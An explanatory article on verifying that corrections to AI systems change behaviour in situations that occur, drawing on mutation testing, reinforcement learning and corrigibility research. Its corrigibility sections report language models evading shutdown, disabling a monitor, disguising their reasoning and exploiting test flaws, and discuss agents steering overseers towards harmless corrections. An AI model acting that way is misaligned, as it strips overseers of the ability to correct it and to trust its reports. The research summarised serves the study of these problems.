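# How to check that a correction to an AI system changes what it does in situations that occur

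## What a correction without effect is

A correction is a change to an AI system that is meant to alter its behaviour. It can be new code, new rules, further training, or an edit to the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine its output). Developers commonly accept a correction once it installs cleanly and passes its tests, but the system may still act no differently in use, because the change may affect only inputs that it never receives. Software testing, circuit design and the theory of sequential decisions all have results about changes without effect, mostly under other names. Corrections can also fall short for other reasons, and the cause may take a long time to find. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether a software fix had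 failed to stop Waymo's driverless cars from passing school buses, and that most of the violations came after the company reported full deployment.

### A delivery robot and three corrections

Take an invented delivery robot in an office building with twelve rooms. It carries parcels between rooms 1 to 5. Rooms 6 to 12 lie behind a door that the robot does not open and that the staff keep shut. The robot does not give way to people, and its maker prepares three corrections:

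- Correction A makes the robot yield to people in rooms 6 to 12.
- Correction B makes it yield to people in room 3.
- Correction C changes only an internal label in room 3. The robot's memory used to file a person there under "obstacle" and now files the same person under "human", but no rule that chooses the robot's movements reads the label.

All three corrections can pass a test, but only B makes any difference to the people in the building. For A, a tester places a simulated robot in room 8, sends a simulated person across its path and watches the robot stop. For C, the tester opens the memory and finds the new label.

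A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, by which a system picks an action from what it observes. The robot's policy takes in the room and the sensor readings and returns a movement, such as stopping or driving on. The *operating conditions* are the stated environment, users and time span the system is intended for. In this example, they are this building with the door shut, its staff and visitors, and a period of one year. A *reachable input* is one that the system has more than zero probability of meeting under those conditions. A person in room 3 is a reachable input, but a person in room 8 is not. Rare inputs also count, so a child on a tricycle in room 3 is reachable if that could happen even once in the year.

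An input is *decision-relevant* if responding to it differently would change an outcome that someone has said matters. A person crossing the robot's path in room 3 is decision-relevant, because what happens to that person depends on whether the robot stops or drives on. A pillar in an empty room 4 is not, if the routes to its left and right take equally long and nobody has asked the robot to take a particular one.

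A *witness* is a reachable input on which the old and new versions behave differently. For correction B, the person crossing room 3 is a witness because the old version drives on and the new one stops. An *empty correction* leaves behaviour the same on every reachable, decision-relevant input. B is therefore not empty, but A and C are. A is empty because the two versions differ only behind the door, and C is empty because the robot moves the same way under either label.

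Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn policies from rewards, have defined reachability formally. A policy π picks action a in state s with probability π(a|s), where the state is the whole situation, robot and room together. The probability that a system following π is in state s at a given step is ρ(s). *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) defines the states reachable by π at that step as those with ρ(s) > 0.

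It follows that correction A changes nothing, which can be shown one step at a time. The old and new robots start in the same place. Whenever they have the same chance of being in each state at one step, they also have the same chances at the next, because they act alike in every state they could be in and the building responds to both in the same way. Their chances are therefore equal at every step. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) uses this fact to search for good policies. If a policy cannot reach a certain state at a certain time, the method replaces the policy's action there with a default one and treats the result as equivalent to the original, which leaves fewer policies to search. A theorem in *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) covers the opposite direction. If two policies give every pair of state and action the same probability,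 they visit the same states and act identically in each, because dividing the probability of the pair by the probability of the state gives π(a|s).

To find out whether the two versions ever behave differently, a checker therefore needs to consider only inputs that the *old* version reaches. Suppose a fourth correction enabled the robot to push the door open. The new version would then reach rooms 6 to 12, which the old one never does, but the two would already have acted differently in front of the door, which the old version also reaches.

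The argument assumes that a correction affects the world only through the robot's actions. If the staff hear that the robot now yields in rooms 6 to 12 and prop the door open as a result, the operating conditions change, and correction A may stop being empty even though the code is the same.

### From a changed line to a visible effect

Software testers use the RIPR model to describe how a defect in a program becomes a failure that somebody sees, and the model works equally well for a change that somebody wants. Johnson-Matthews sets out its four conditions in *Revisiting the RIPR Model*. Execution must reach the faulty place in the program (reachability), the fault must make the program's internal state incorrect (infection), the incorrect state must carry through to some output or final state (propagation), and the tester must observe part of what is incorrect (revealability).

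The middle links go back to work around 1990. *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis* (Voas, 1990) describes a method for finding places in a program where faults can easily hide. The method runs the program many times and doesn't need its specification. One part estimates how often common kinds of fault at a given place disturb the program's internal state. The other part disturbs the state deliberately and estimates how often the output changes. Voas calls a place with little influence on the output "fault insensitive". A correction there would be as hard to see from outside as a fault. The fourth link was added later, according to *FLIMs* (2025), because an output can be wrong without any test checking it.

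Correction A breaks at the first link. In code, it might be a branch that stops the robot if the room number is 6 or higher and a person is near. The robot evaluates the first half of that condition in room 3 every day, finds it false, and never executes the instruction to stop. Correction C breaks at the third link. The robot reaches the changed code in room 3 and its memory differs afterwards, but the difference doesn't reach its output. This conclusion depends on what counts as output. If the robot exported its memory to a log that a safety auditor reads, the label would be an output and C might matter.

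The same change can break at the third link on some inputs and pass it on others. Consider a program that returns the smaller of two numbers, x and y. It first stores x as a provisional answer, then replaces it with y if y is less than x. Suppose we change the first line to store y instead. Every run reaches that line, and the state differs from the original's whenever x and y differ. With x = 7 and y = 3, the altered program stores 3 where the original stores 7, but the next line sets the answer to 3 in both, so both return 3. With x = 3 and y = 7, the original returns 3 and the altered program returns 7. The outputs differ exactly when y is greater than x, the condition derived in *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024). Suppose we instead change the original program to compare y with the provisional answer rather than with x. The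 two are equal at that line, so the state is the same on every input, and testers call such an altered copy an equivalent mutant.

A change can also pass every link without affecting any outcome that anyone has said matters. Suppose a correction makes the robot pass the pillar on the left instead of the right in room 4, which is empty. An observer sees the new route, so the input is a witness, but none of those outcomes has changed.

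Designers of digital circuits have separate names for all of these situations, which *Simulation-Guided Boolean Resubstitution* (2020) lists as kinds of "don't-care". Some combinations of values never occur inside a circuit, like rooms 6 to 12. For example, if an AND gate and an OR gate have the same inputs, the AND gate can never output 1 while the OR gate outputs 0. On some inputs, flipping a gate's value leaves the circuit's outputs unchanged, as with the label in room 3. On others, the output itself does not matter, as with the pillar. Circuit designers welcome these cases because they can simplify a gate freely wherever its value makes no difference, but the cases are a problem for someone who has installed a correction, because the correction may make no difference either.

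### How often changes get through

Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, measured the links in ten open-source Java projects. They used mutations, which are small deliberate changes that a tool makes to imitate faults, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to". They ran the projects' tests on 43,577 mutations, in more than 1.1 million test runs. In each run they compared the program's memory with that of the unchanged program twice, once when the block of code containing the mutation first finished after executing it and again when the test ended. They also recorded whether the test passed.

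Depending on the project, the state had changed at the first point in 64.3 to 94.1 per cent of the runs that reached the mutation. In 84.9 to 92.6 per cent of the runs where it had changed, the difference lasted until the end of the test. A difference at the end led less reliably to a failed test. In nine of the projects, 60.3 to 95.2 per cent of the runs that ended with a difference also failed their test. In the tenth, jline-reader, about 75 per cent of runs ended with a difference and only 22 per cent failed.

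An example from the same paper shows how a test can miss a difference it could have detected. A customer has 10 in a wallet, and a program charges 10 for a month and marks the customer as an active member. The original program cancels the membership only if the wallet is below zero, but a mutation makes it cancel at zero too. The test still passes, because it checks that the charge went through and that the wallet is empty, but doesn't check the membership. Across the ten projects, the existing tests could have caught an average of 51.8 per cent of the undetected mutations if something had compared the program's state. Checks in the test code alone would have caught 41.3 per cent.

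Passing the same tests is weak evidence that the old and new versions of a system behave alike. Comparing their internal states reveals more differences, but a difference in state alone is not an effect, as correction C illustrates. Mutations that only shifted a boundary altered the state less often (in 29.4 per cent of the runs that reached them) than those that reversed a condition (80.3 per cent). A correction that moves a threshold slightly, say from stopping when a person is less than one metre away to stopping at one metre or less, resembles the boundary mutations, and ordinary tests will often miss it.

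Du and colleagues left out runs that never reached the mutation, so their percentages don't cover the link where correction A fails. Mutations may also behave differently from the faults that programmers make. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) found that real faults hardly ever lost their effect before reaching the output when a test exercised a single unit of code, but did so more often when the input went to the whole system. Corrections are deliberate, and may not resemble either mutations or real faults.

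The programs in both studies were also conventional. A neural network uses an edited weight on nearly every input, so the first two links almost always hold, and whether the correction has an effect depends on the third. If an edit shifts the robot's internal scores in room 3 by too little to change which movement scores highest, it fails in the same way as C. If it changes the highest-scoring movement only for scenes from behind the door, it fails in the same way as A, even though the robot uses the edited weight all day.

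### One witness against every input

To prove that a correction has an effect, a checker needs only one witness, meaning a reachable input on which the correction changes what the system does. If that witness is also decision-relevant, the correction is not empty. Proving that a correction is empty requires an argument that covers every reachable input.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra similarly said that testing can show that faults are present but never that they are absent. This is slightly too strong, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, because a program with finitely many possible inputs can be tested on all of them. If the robot's policy read only the room number and whether a person was near, it would have ten reachable inputs in rooms 1 to 5, and a checker could quickly compare the two versions on each. If the robot had a modest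 camera, with 640 by 480 pixels in 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images would have about 740,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are noise that no building would produce, but nobody has a list of the rest.

A long random sample with no witnesses limits how common witnesses can be, but it does not show that there are none. If one encounter in a thousand is a witness, and a checker compares the versions on a thousand encounters drawn independently at random, the chance of seeing no difference is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent.

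Even the easy half of the task has two conditions. The input must be reachable, which rules out the simulated person in room 8, however clearly the robot stops for that person. A scene from the robot's own log is safer, because it has already happened under the operating conditions. The difference in behavior must also come from the correction. A policy that acts partly at random can behave differently in two runs of the same version, so the checker first needs to measure how much such runs differ by chance (the noise baseline). Du and colleagues handled this problem in ordinary software by running each test ten times on the unchanged program and excluding from the comparison any value that varied.

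Engineers use reachability analysis to compute the set of states that a system can get into from its starting states. An argument that a correction changes nothing in situations that occur has to cover all of these states. Coverage measures how much of a program, a network or an input space a set of tests has exercised. Mutation testing makes small changes to copies of a system and counts how many of them the tests detect, which indicates how strong the evidence from a passed test is.

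## Why a permitted correction can turn out to change nothing

A permitted correction is one that the system, its maker or some rule allows. It can still change nothing about what the system does in practice, usually because the developers change the wrong thing by accident, because they train the system on too narrow a set of cases, or because whoever grants permission allows only harmless changes.

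### Accident, narrow training and selection

Suppose the delivery robot's developer writes correction A because her test scene is set in room 8. She has repaired a dead branch, which is code that never runs under the operating conditions. With correction C, she changes the wrong mechanism because she mistakenly believes that the movement rules read the label in the robot's memory. She meant both corrections to have an effect, but comparing the old and new versions once in room 3 would show that neither does.

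Narrow training is harder to spot because it leaves no dead branch to find. Suppose the robot's policy is a neural network, and the maker trains it to stop in 2,000 simulated scenes, each showing an adult in a yellow vest. A network that stops for people and one that stops for yellow patches fit these scenes equally well. If the maker gets the network that stops for yellow patches and nobody in the building wears yellow, the robot may drive on as before. Setting aside 200 of the scenes as a test would not reveal the problem, because the people in them wear vests too. More often the correction works in part. If the robot stopped for a visitor in a yellow coat, that case would be a witness and the correction would not be empty, but it would still fail nearly everyone else. Narrow training causes similar problems in language models.

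Selection can favour empty corrections even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the maker lets the building's safety committee propose corrections but refuses most of those that slow deliveries. B slows them by making the robot wait for people, while A and C do not. If the committee proposes 100 corrections, of which 20 are empty, and the maker accepts all the empty ones and one in ten of the rest, then 28 are accepted and 20 of those (71 per cent) are empty. The maker may have no wish to deceive anyone. It also doesn't need a way to recognise empty corrections, which no general procedure could do for arbitrary programs, because the effect on delivery times already separates them from the rest well enough.

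### Accepting a correction and being changed by it

An AI system might also do the selecting itself, by resisting some corrections and tolerating others. Research on this possibility calls an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term and set four criteria. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

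Soares and colleagues were concerned that most goals give an agent a reason to resist correction. An agent that maximises some quantity U will usually achieve less U if its programmers make it pursue something else. They studied the problem using a shutdown button. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of U from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, and its programmers will press the button with probability one half. It expects 6 units, so it would give up 1 to block the button and get 9. If shutting down gave it 20, it would instead have a reason to get the button pressed. Giving it 10 in both cases removes both incentives, but Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

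All four criteria concern how an agent treats attempts to correct it. They don't require the corrections to have any effect. This is easy to overlook in the shutdown example because turning off a working agent nearly always changes what it does, but other corrections may change nothing. The robot could satisfy every criterion while its programmers install correction A, whereas a robot that blocked correction B would be refusing a change that mattered.

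An agent may also accept corrections that have some effect but leave the main error in place. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction but is uncertain what satisfies them. It would be keen to learn whether people prefer opiates or stimulants, but it would resist if they tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) has a formal model of shutdown with separate variables for whether the human asks for shutdown, whether the agent decides to obey, and whether the system actually shuts down. The last two can differ because an agent that has already created other agents may decide to obey while those others keep running.

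Carey and Everitt also distinguish a stronger and a weaker form of obedience. An obedient agent would certainly shut down if asked, whether or not anyone ever asks. An agent is obedient "on distribution" if there is zero probability that the human asks it to shut down and it keeps running. A chatbot that talks its user out of ever asking automatically meets the weaker condition, so they also require a "vigilant" human, who asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for the human. A correction similarly needs an overseer who asks for the right change, a system that accepts it, and an input that can occur and on which the change affects what the system does.

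### Turner's model of an agent that can refuse

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner starts *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021) from a small model of his in which an agent accepts mainly the corrections it needs least. The agent moves between three places, A, B and C, for ten steps. It starts at B and receives a reward only at the end, depending on where it is. On the first step it can go left, go right, do nothing, or choose "disable". If it disables correction, it can move freely. If it does anything else, its overseers replace its policy with one that leads to A, and its own preferences no longer matter.

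Turner calls the agent *weakly corrigible* to the new policy if at least one of its best plans avoids "disable", and *strictly corrigible* if all of them do. Suppose first that the reward depends only on the final place:

- If A is worth 1, B 3 and C 0, the agent disables correction and goes to B.
- If A is worth 3, B 1 and C 0, the agent ends at A whether or not it accepts the correction. It is weakly corrigible, but the correction doesn't change where it ends up.
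- If A and B are both worth 3 and C is worth 0, the agent is again weakly corrigible. This time the correction can matter, because the agent might otherwise have gone to B.

If the agent values the three places differently, it accepts the correction only when A is its favourite, which is the case in a third of the possible orderings. It is never strictly corrigible, because it could also disable correction and walk to A by itself. So unless there is a tie for the best place, no correction that this agent accepts changes where it ends up.

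Strict corrigibility becomes possible if the reward can also depend on whether the overseers corrected the agent. There are then four distinct endings: A after a correction, and A, B or C without one. If all four have different values, the agent strictly prefers correction in the quarter of the orderings that put the corrected ending first.

Turner remarks that if overseers can correct such an agent to go where they want, it already wanted to go there. When the agent has a single best ending, the new policy adds no information about where to go. The correction can still change where the agent ends up. An agent might value reaching A after a correction at 10, reaching B without one at 5, and everything else at 0. It welcomes the correction and goes to A, but it would have gone to B if its overseers had no correction to offer.

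Overseers usually want to be able to redirect an agent to any of several places. If the reward depends only on the place, the agent accepts every redirection only when all the places are worth the same to it, and then it has no preference to correct. If the agent values any outcome where it is corrected above any outcome where it isn't, it also accepts every redirection, but it has a reason to manipulate its overseers into correcting it when they otherwise wouldn't.

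Turner acknowledges that the model is greatly simplified. The agent treats a correction as a forced change of policy, which avoids the question of how it should reason about its future self. Turner thinks the most important assumption is that the overseers' choice of correction does not depend on the state of the world. If it did, the agent might steer them towards a correction that serves its original goal. Turner later added a warning that treating reward as the goal of a trained system can seriously mislead people about how AI works.

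The fractions count every ordering of the endings equally, but real systems do not get their goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that self-preservation might not serve them all. Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. Three of the models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. Thorstad considers this weak evidence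 that resistance is widespread, and it does come from a single task. But even if a system never resists correction, its maker can still allow only harmless corrections.

### Goals that accept updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, offers a way round the conflict in Turner's model. The method turns nearly any goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates sent through designated channels. It first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so that the agent has no reason to try to block one. It then rewards each action a in state s with Q(s, a with refusal), the total reward the agent would expect under the original goal if it refused all updates, and adds a small bonus δ if the agent chooses to accept them.

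Suppose an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and can first make a detour to a button that disables such requests. With invented numbers, the original goal gives 10 for going straight and refusing, 8 for the detour, and 5 for going straight and accepting. The new goal gives 10 for going straight and 8 for the detour, whether the agent accepts or refuses, and then adds 0.1 for accepting. Going straight and accepting now scores highest, at 10.1. The agent receives this score when it selects the action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for the future.

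Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent was supposed to disable an unauthorised shutdown signal but accept an authorised one. It usually did this with the transformed goal, but almost never with standard training, with extra rewards for updates, or with acceptance written into its code. In the other, an agent earned rewards for picking fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update to a policy that avoids unripe fruit. The agent with the transformed goal made choices closest to those of an agent trained without any updates, although a large reward for being updated worked about as well.

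Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When Hudson told them that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4 per cent of the time. Instructions describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1.0 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3 to 0.1 per cent. The models still cheated in 92.2 per cent of cases, up from 87.0 per cent. Hudson intended them to keep pursuing the original goal and only stop evading shutdown, so the method worked as intended. The result also shows that a system can become much more willing to accept control without behaving any better at its task.

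The same gap exists in the theory. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent would choose the same actions even if updates were guaranteed to leave its goal unchanged. This definition concerns how the possibility of an update affects the agent's actions, and the bonus for accepting an update is the same whatever the update contains. If the delivery robot had a transformed goal, it would accept correction A as readily as correction B. The updates in the experiments either shut the agent down or gave it a deliberately different policy, so Hudson did not test an update that might change nothing.

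### Measuring an overseer's influence

If acceptance is a poor guide, a checker might try to measure how much an overseer's choices influence the system. Turner proposes a measure based on mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. It is counted in bits, and one bit is enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The measure is

max I(π_H ; π_AI),

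where π_H is the human's policy now, π_AI is the AI's policy at some later time, and I is the mutual information between them, given the current state and the AI's current policy. The maximum is over all the ways in which the human might choose among the policies available to them. Engineers call such a maximum the capacity of a channel, in this case the channel from the overseer to the AI's policy.

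An empty correction can score well on this measure. Suppose an overseer can set only whether the delivery robot yields to people in each of the twelve rooms. If the robot accepts every setting, there are 2¹² possible policies, so the capacity is 12 bits. A robot that accepts changes only for rooms 1 to 5 scores 5 bits, while one that accepts changes only for rooms 6 to 12, which are behind the closed door, scores 7.

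Turner notes that an AI might steer people towards changing its policy only in situations that never arise. If people could install any policy, such steering would lower the score, as the fall from 12 bits to 7 shows. But tailcalled argued in a comment on the post that an AI trying to maximise the score would begin with changes to irrelevant cases, because a more important change might stop it from finding further ways to be changed. Turner replied that the post offered a measurement, not a solution, and he warns in the post against setting a capable AI to optimise the measure.

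The comment by tailcalled also points out that a policy is only distantly connected to its effects. The remedy is to replace the AI's policy in the formula with something closer to those effects, either what the robot does over the year or the outcomes that someone has said matter. The table compares these versions of the formula when the overseer simply chooses whether to install a correction. It assumes that someone crosses the robot's path in room 3 during the year and that the robot passes the pillar in room 4.

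| Correction | Bits of influence on the policy | On behaviour over the year | On outcomes that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yield in rooms 6 to 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: yield in room 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: change the label only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass the pillar on the left | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Correction A scores zero on behaviour because someone who watched the robot all year could not tell which version was running. Every empty correction scores zero in the last column because any difference it makes does not affect the outcomes in that column.

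A low score can also mean that the situation a correction applies to rarely occurs. If there were only a one-in-four chance of anyone crossing the robot's path in room 3 all year, B would score 0.25 bits in the last two columns. That correction is not empty, and it could still prevent a serious injury.

An AI can score high even if people's influence over it isn't useful. Turner concedes that an AI could do the opposite of whatever people ask and still let them influence it. Another commenter on the post imagines 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. Free choice among only the bad policies would score about 166 bits, compared with about 100 for free choice among only the good ones. The maximum also counts choices that the overseer would never make in practice. These scores help to find corrections that have no effect, but someone still has to judge whether an effect is the right one.

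### Who should choose the corrections and the tests

The party whose behaviour a correction is meant to change, whether the AI system or the company that makes it, should not choose the permitted corrections or the test inputs. If the robot's maker controls only the permissions, it can accept A and refuse B, but an independent test in room 3 will show that A does nothing. If it also controls the tests, it can place every simulated person in room 8 and report that the robot stopped each time.

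Somebody has to restrict corrections, because an agent that accepts every update will also accept harmful ones. Hudson warns that people could use corrigibility to turn an AI away from a broadly beneficial goal towards private interests, and calls for care in deciding who may send updates and which updates they may send. The delivery robot's maker should be able to object that a correction would make the robot block a fire exit, but the safety committee or another outside body should decide whether the objection holds. The committee should also record refused corrections and test them in simulation on the same inputs as the accepted ones. If the refused corrections regularly change what the robot does and the accepted ones do not, the way corrections are selected is a likely reason the accepted ones change nothing.

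Once the correction is final, someone other than the maker can draw test scenes at random from the robot's logs, so that nobody can fit the correction to them. The maker, who knows the robot best, should be free to add scenes but not to remove any. The logs also need some protection, because a robot that avoids room 3 whenever people are around will leave few scenes in which yielding could matter. A system that helps to write its own tests can influence them more directly.

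A system can also influence what its overseers ask for without refusing anything. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent could satisfy all their conditions for shutdown and still manipulate people's instructions on other matters, as long as it did enough good to be worth keeping running. Overseers should therefore write down the change they want before consulting the system about it.

Having an outside tester choose the test situation offers less protection against accidents, because a tester who has never visited the building may also put the simulated person in room 8.

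## State what should change and which inputs matter

An acceptance criterion states what a correction has to do to count as working. The checker writes it before running any test, so that nobody can pass the correction by later choosing a room where it happens to work. The table shows the criterion's five parts for correction B, using invented numbers.

| Part | Entry for correction B |
|---|---|
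| Operating conditions | This building with the door to rooms 6 to 12 shut, its staff and visitors, for one year |
| Inputs on which behaviour must change | The robot is moving in room 3, and a person of any age, in any clothing, is about to cross its path within 2 metres |
| Required new behaviour | The robot stops at least half a metre from the person and waits until the path is clear |
| Inputs on which behaviour must stay the same | Room 3 with nobody near the path, and everything in rooms 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
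| Smallest effect that counts | Out of every 100 such crossings, the robot stops in at least 90 more than the old version does |

Writing the fourth row exposes a gap in B. The robot will still drive on when someone crosses its path in room 1, and the safety committee may now decide it wants a different correction.

The second and third rows have a form that engineers also use to verify neural networks. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) write a requirement as a precondition, which defines a region of inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must meet in that region. To build a region, they take the sensor readings from one step before their simulated robot hits an obstacle and turn each into a small interval, 0.05 wide in their example. A checker could build the region for the second row from logged near misses in the same way, but if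 every near miss involved an adult, the region might leave out children.

Engineers of self-driving vehicles call the first row the operational design domain. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should detect when its stated conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. The British standards body BSI (2023) notes that the area where a vehicle operates may have conditions outside that domain. If a cleaner leaves the door open, the robot can reach room 8 regardless of what is written in the first row, so the row should also name whoever keeps the door shut.

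Makers of AI medical devices in the US can get changes approved in advance under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). An earlier text of the guidance, reproduced by the company Innolitics, recommends that the maker's plan describe the changes and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact.

### What an action is worth

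Reinforcement learning has a standard measure of how much difference an action makes at a decision-relevant input. Let reward be a number that stands for the outcomes that matter. The value V_π(s) is the total reward that a system following policy π can expect from state s onwards. Q_π(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a in s once and then goes back to following π. The *advantage* of the action is the difference between them:

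A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s).

Suppose a robot loses 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for the delay when it stops, and driving on in front of a person causes a collision one time in a hundred. The old robot always drives on, so it loses an average of 10 points at each crossing. Stopping loses 1 point, so its advantage is 9 points. Passing the pillar on the left instead of the right has an advantage of zero.

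Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, use advantages to compare two whole policies. Their performance difference lemma, in slightly different notation, is

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d_π′(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) A_π(s, a).

- π is the old policy and π′ the new one.
- J is the total reward that a policy can expect from the start.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now.
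- d_π′(s) is the share of its time that the new policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted in the same way. The shares add up to 1.
- π′(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in s.
- A_π(s, a) is the advantage of that action over the old policy's usual choice.
- 1/(1 − γ) turns an average per step into a total, because 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to it.

The proof follows the new policy one step at a time. Each step contributes the reward just earned, plus the old policy's discounted value of the next state, minus its value of the current state. On average, this equals the action's advantage under the old policy. In the discounted sum over all steps, the old policy's value of every state after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the new policy's total discounted reward minus the old policy's value of the starting state.

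A state that the new policy never visits contributes nothing to the result, because its term is multiplied by d_π′(s), which is zero. Stopping for a person in room 8 would have a large advantage, but the robot never goes there, so correction A contributes nothing. A state also contributes nothing if both policies act the same way in it, as with correction C, or if their actions are equally good, as with the pillar.

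A correction can have a total effect of zero without being empty. For example, it could make the robot safer for adults and more dangerous for children by the same amount. The last row of the criterion should therefore set a figure for each group of inputs that someone cares about.

The robot's operating conditions cover one year, so we can sum over the steps of that year without a discount. The course note *Performance Difference Lemma* includes this version as an exercise. If people cross the robot's path 200 times in room 3, correction B is worth 200 × 9 = 1,800 points.

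The formula counts the new policy's visits. This matters when a correction lets the robot push the door open, because the new version then goes into rooms 6 to 12, and its behavior there counts even though the old version's logs give those rooms no weight. Kakade and Langford describe a mismatch in which the possible improvement can look small when averaged over the states the current policy visits, even if a much better policy exists. The old version's visits are still enough to show whether the two versions differ at all.

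### Finding the choices that matter

A checker seldom knows the advantages in a complex system. A cruder approach is to replace some of the system's choices and see whether the result gets worse. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) did this for game-playing policies, replacing choices with a default of repeating the previous action.

When a run first reaches a state, Pouget and colleagues' method picks at random between the default action and the policy's own action, and it keeps that choice if the run returns to the state. It marks each run as a pass or a fail, for example by whether the score exceeded a threshold. For every state, it counts the passes and failures under each action. If 40 of 50 runs fail with the default and only 5 of 50 fail with the policy's own action, the choice in that state probably matters. The researchers scored the states with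 four formulas that programmers use to locate the cause of a bug.

To test the ranking, they built pruned policies that made their own choices only in the top-ranked states and used the default everywhere else. They measured how many states a pruned policy needed to regain 90 per cent of the original reward, and compared this with a random ranking:

| Game | States needed, ranked | States needed, random order | Steps using the policy's own choice, ranked |
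|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 31% | 65% | 22% |
| MiniGrid (walking through a grid) | 49% | 99% | 76% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% |

The last column qualifies the first, because a small share of the states can take up most of the steps. In Space Invaders, 30 per cent of the states were enough, but the policy spent 93 per cent of its steps in them. In 6 of the 23 Atari games, the ranked policy never regained 90 per cent. How often a state occurred was also a poor guide to its importance. In CartPole, the pole is usually near the centre, but the choices that matter most come when it is about to fall.

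This kind of ranking can mislead someone checking a correction. When a person crosses room 3, the old robot drives on, as it would if its choice were replaced with "repeat the previous action". The replacement changes nothing, so the method would rank the crossing as unimportant. The checker should rank the new version's choices instead, because replacing a stop with driving on makes a difference. Testing only the top of the list is also risky. Pouget and colleagues found that a good and a bad CartPole policy agreed on 80 per cent of actions in the top tenth of states, and most of the difference between them lay further down the ranking.

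Later methods vary the alternative action or the way they score it. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) uses random actions and replaces the bug-finding formulas with an estimate of causal effect. StateMask, which *RICE* (2024) describes, trains a second network to find steps at which random actions leave the final reward unchanged. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that search the web to answer questions. At 294 points in 70 tasks, it drew new actions from the model itself and let the model finish. The new actions had almost no effect on the outcome at more than half of the points and a large effect at about 10 per cent. Even a serious mistake would score zero on this measure if the model made it every time.

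Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, look for the small error that does the most harm. When a robot arm picks up a hammer, their measure peaks just before the grasp, while the gripper is lining up with the handle. Two measures based on how value varies across all possible actions missed that phase and peaked during contact. The right measure depends on which errors the checker expects.

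For a particular correction, the checker already knows which two actions to compare, the old one and the new one. The checker can save a state where the versions differ, try each action there, and let the same policy continue from both. *Learning When to Think* (2026) distinguishes this test, which isolates a single decision, from full runs, which also include changes in the states visited later. The single-decision test estimates an advantage, and full runs estimate the whole sum in the lemma.

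Pouget and colleagues give the lowest score to any state that their runs never visit. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) instead rank every state in a model of the environment by how much the choice of action can change the best achievable chance of staying safe. They then check the policy's choices in the highest-ranked states and recalculate. In a small grid with lava, checking 33 choices was enough to show that the policy was safe from 145 of the 196 states and unsafe from the other 51. The method needs a model of the environment. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, they had to group similar states and test a fifth of each group, which can miss unsafe behaviour. The method would also rank a person in room 8 as highly as one in room 3, so testers still need to work out which inputs are reachable.

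### Never, rarely, and never because of the behaviour itself

The checker can ignore an input that never occurs under either version if nobody acts on what the system would do there. But a rare input can matter if the correction makes a large enough difference when it occurs. Suppose the building has a 2 per cent chance of a fire in the year, and a correction that makes the robot clear the corridor would save 100,000 points if there were one. The correction is worth an expected 2,000 points, more than B, although it will probably never be used. Kakade and Langford warn that expected reward is insensitive to improvements in unlikely states, even when good performance depends on them. For an emergency response, the acceptance criterion should state the required behaviour *given* a fire, and the checker should stage one, because waiting for a fire to appear in the logs would take far too many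 runs.

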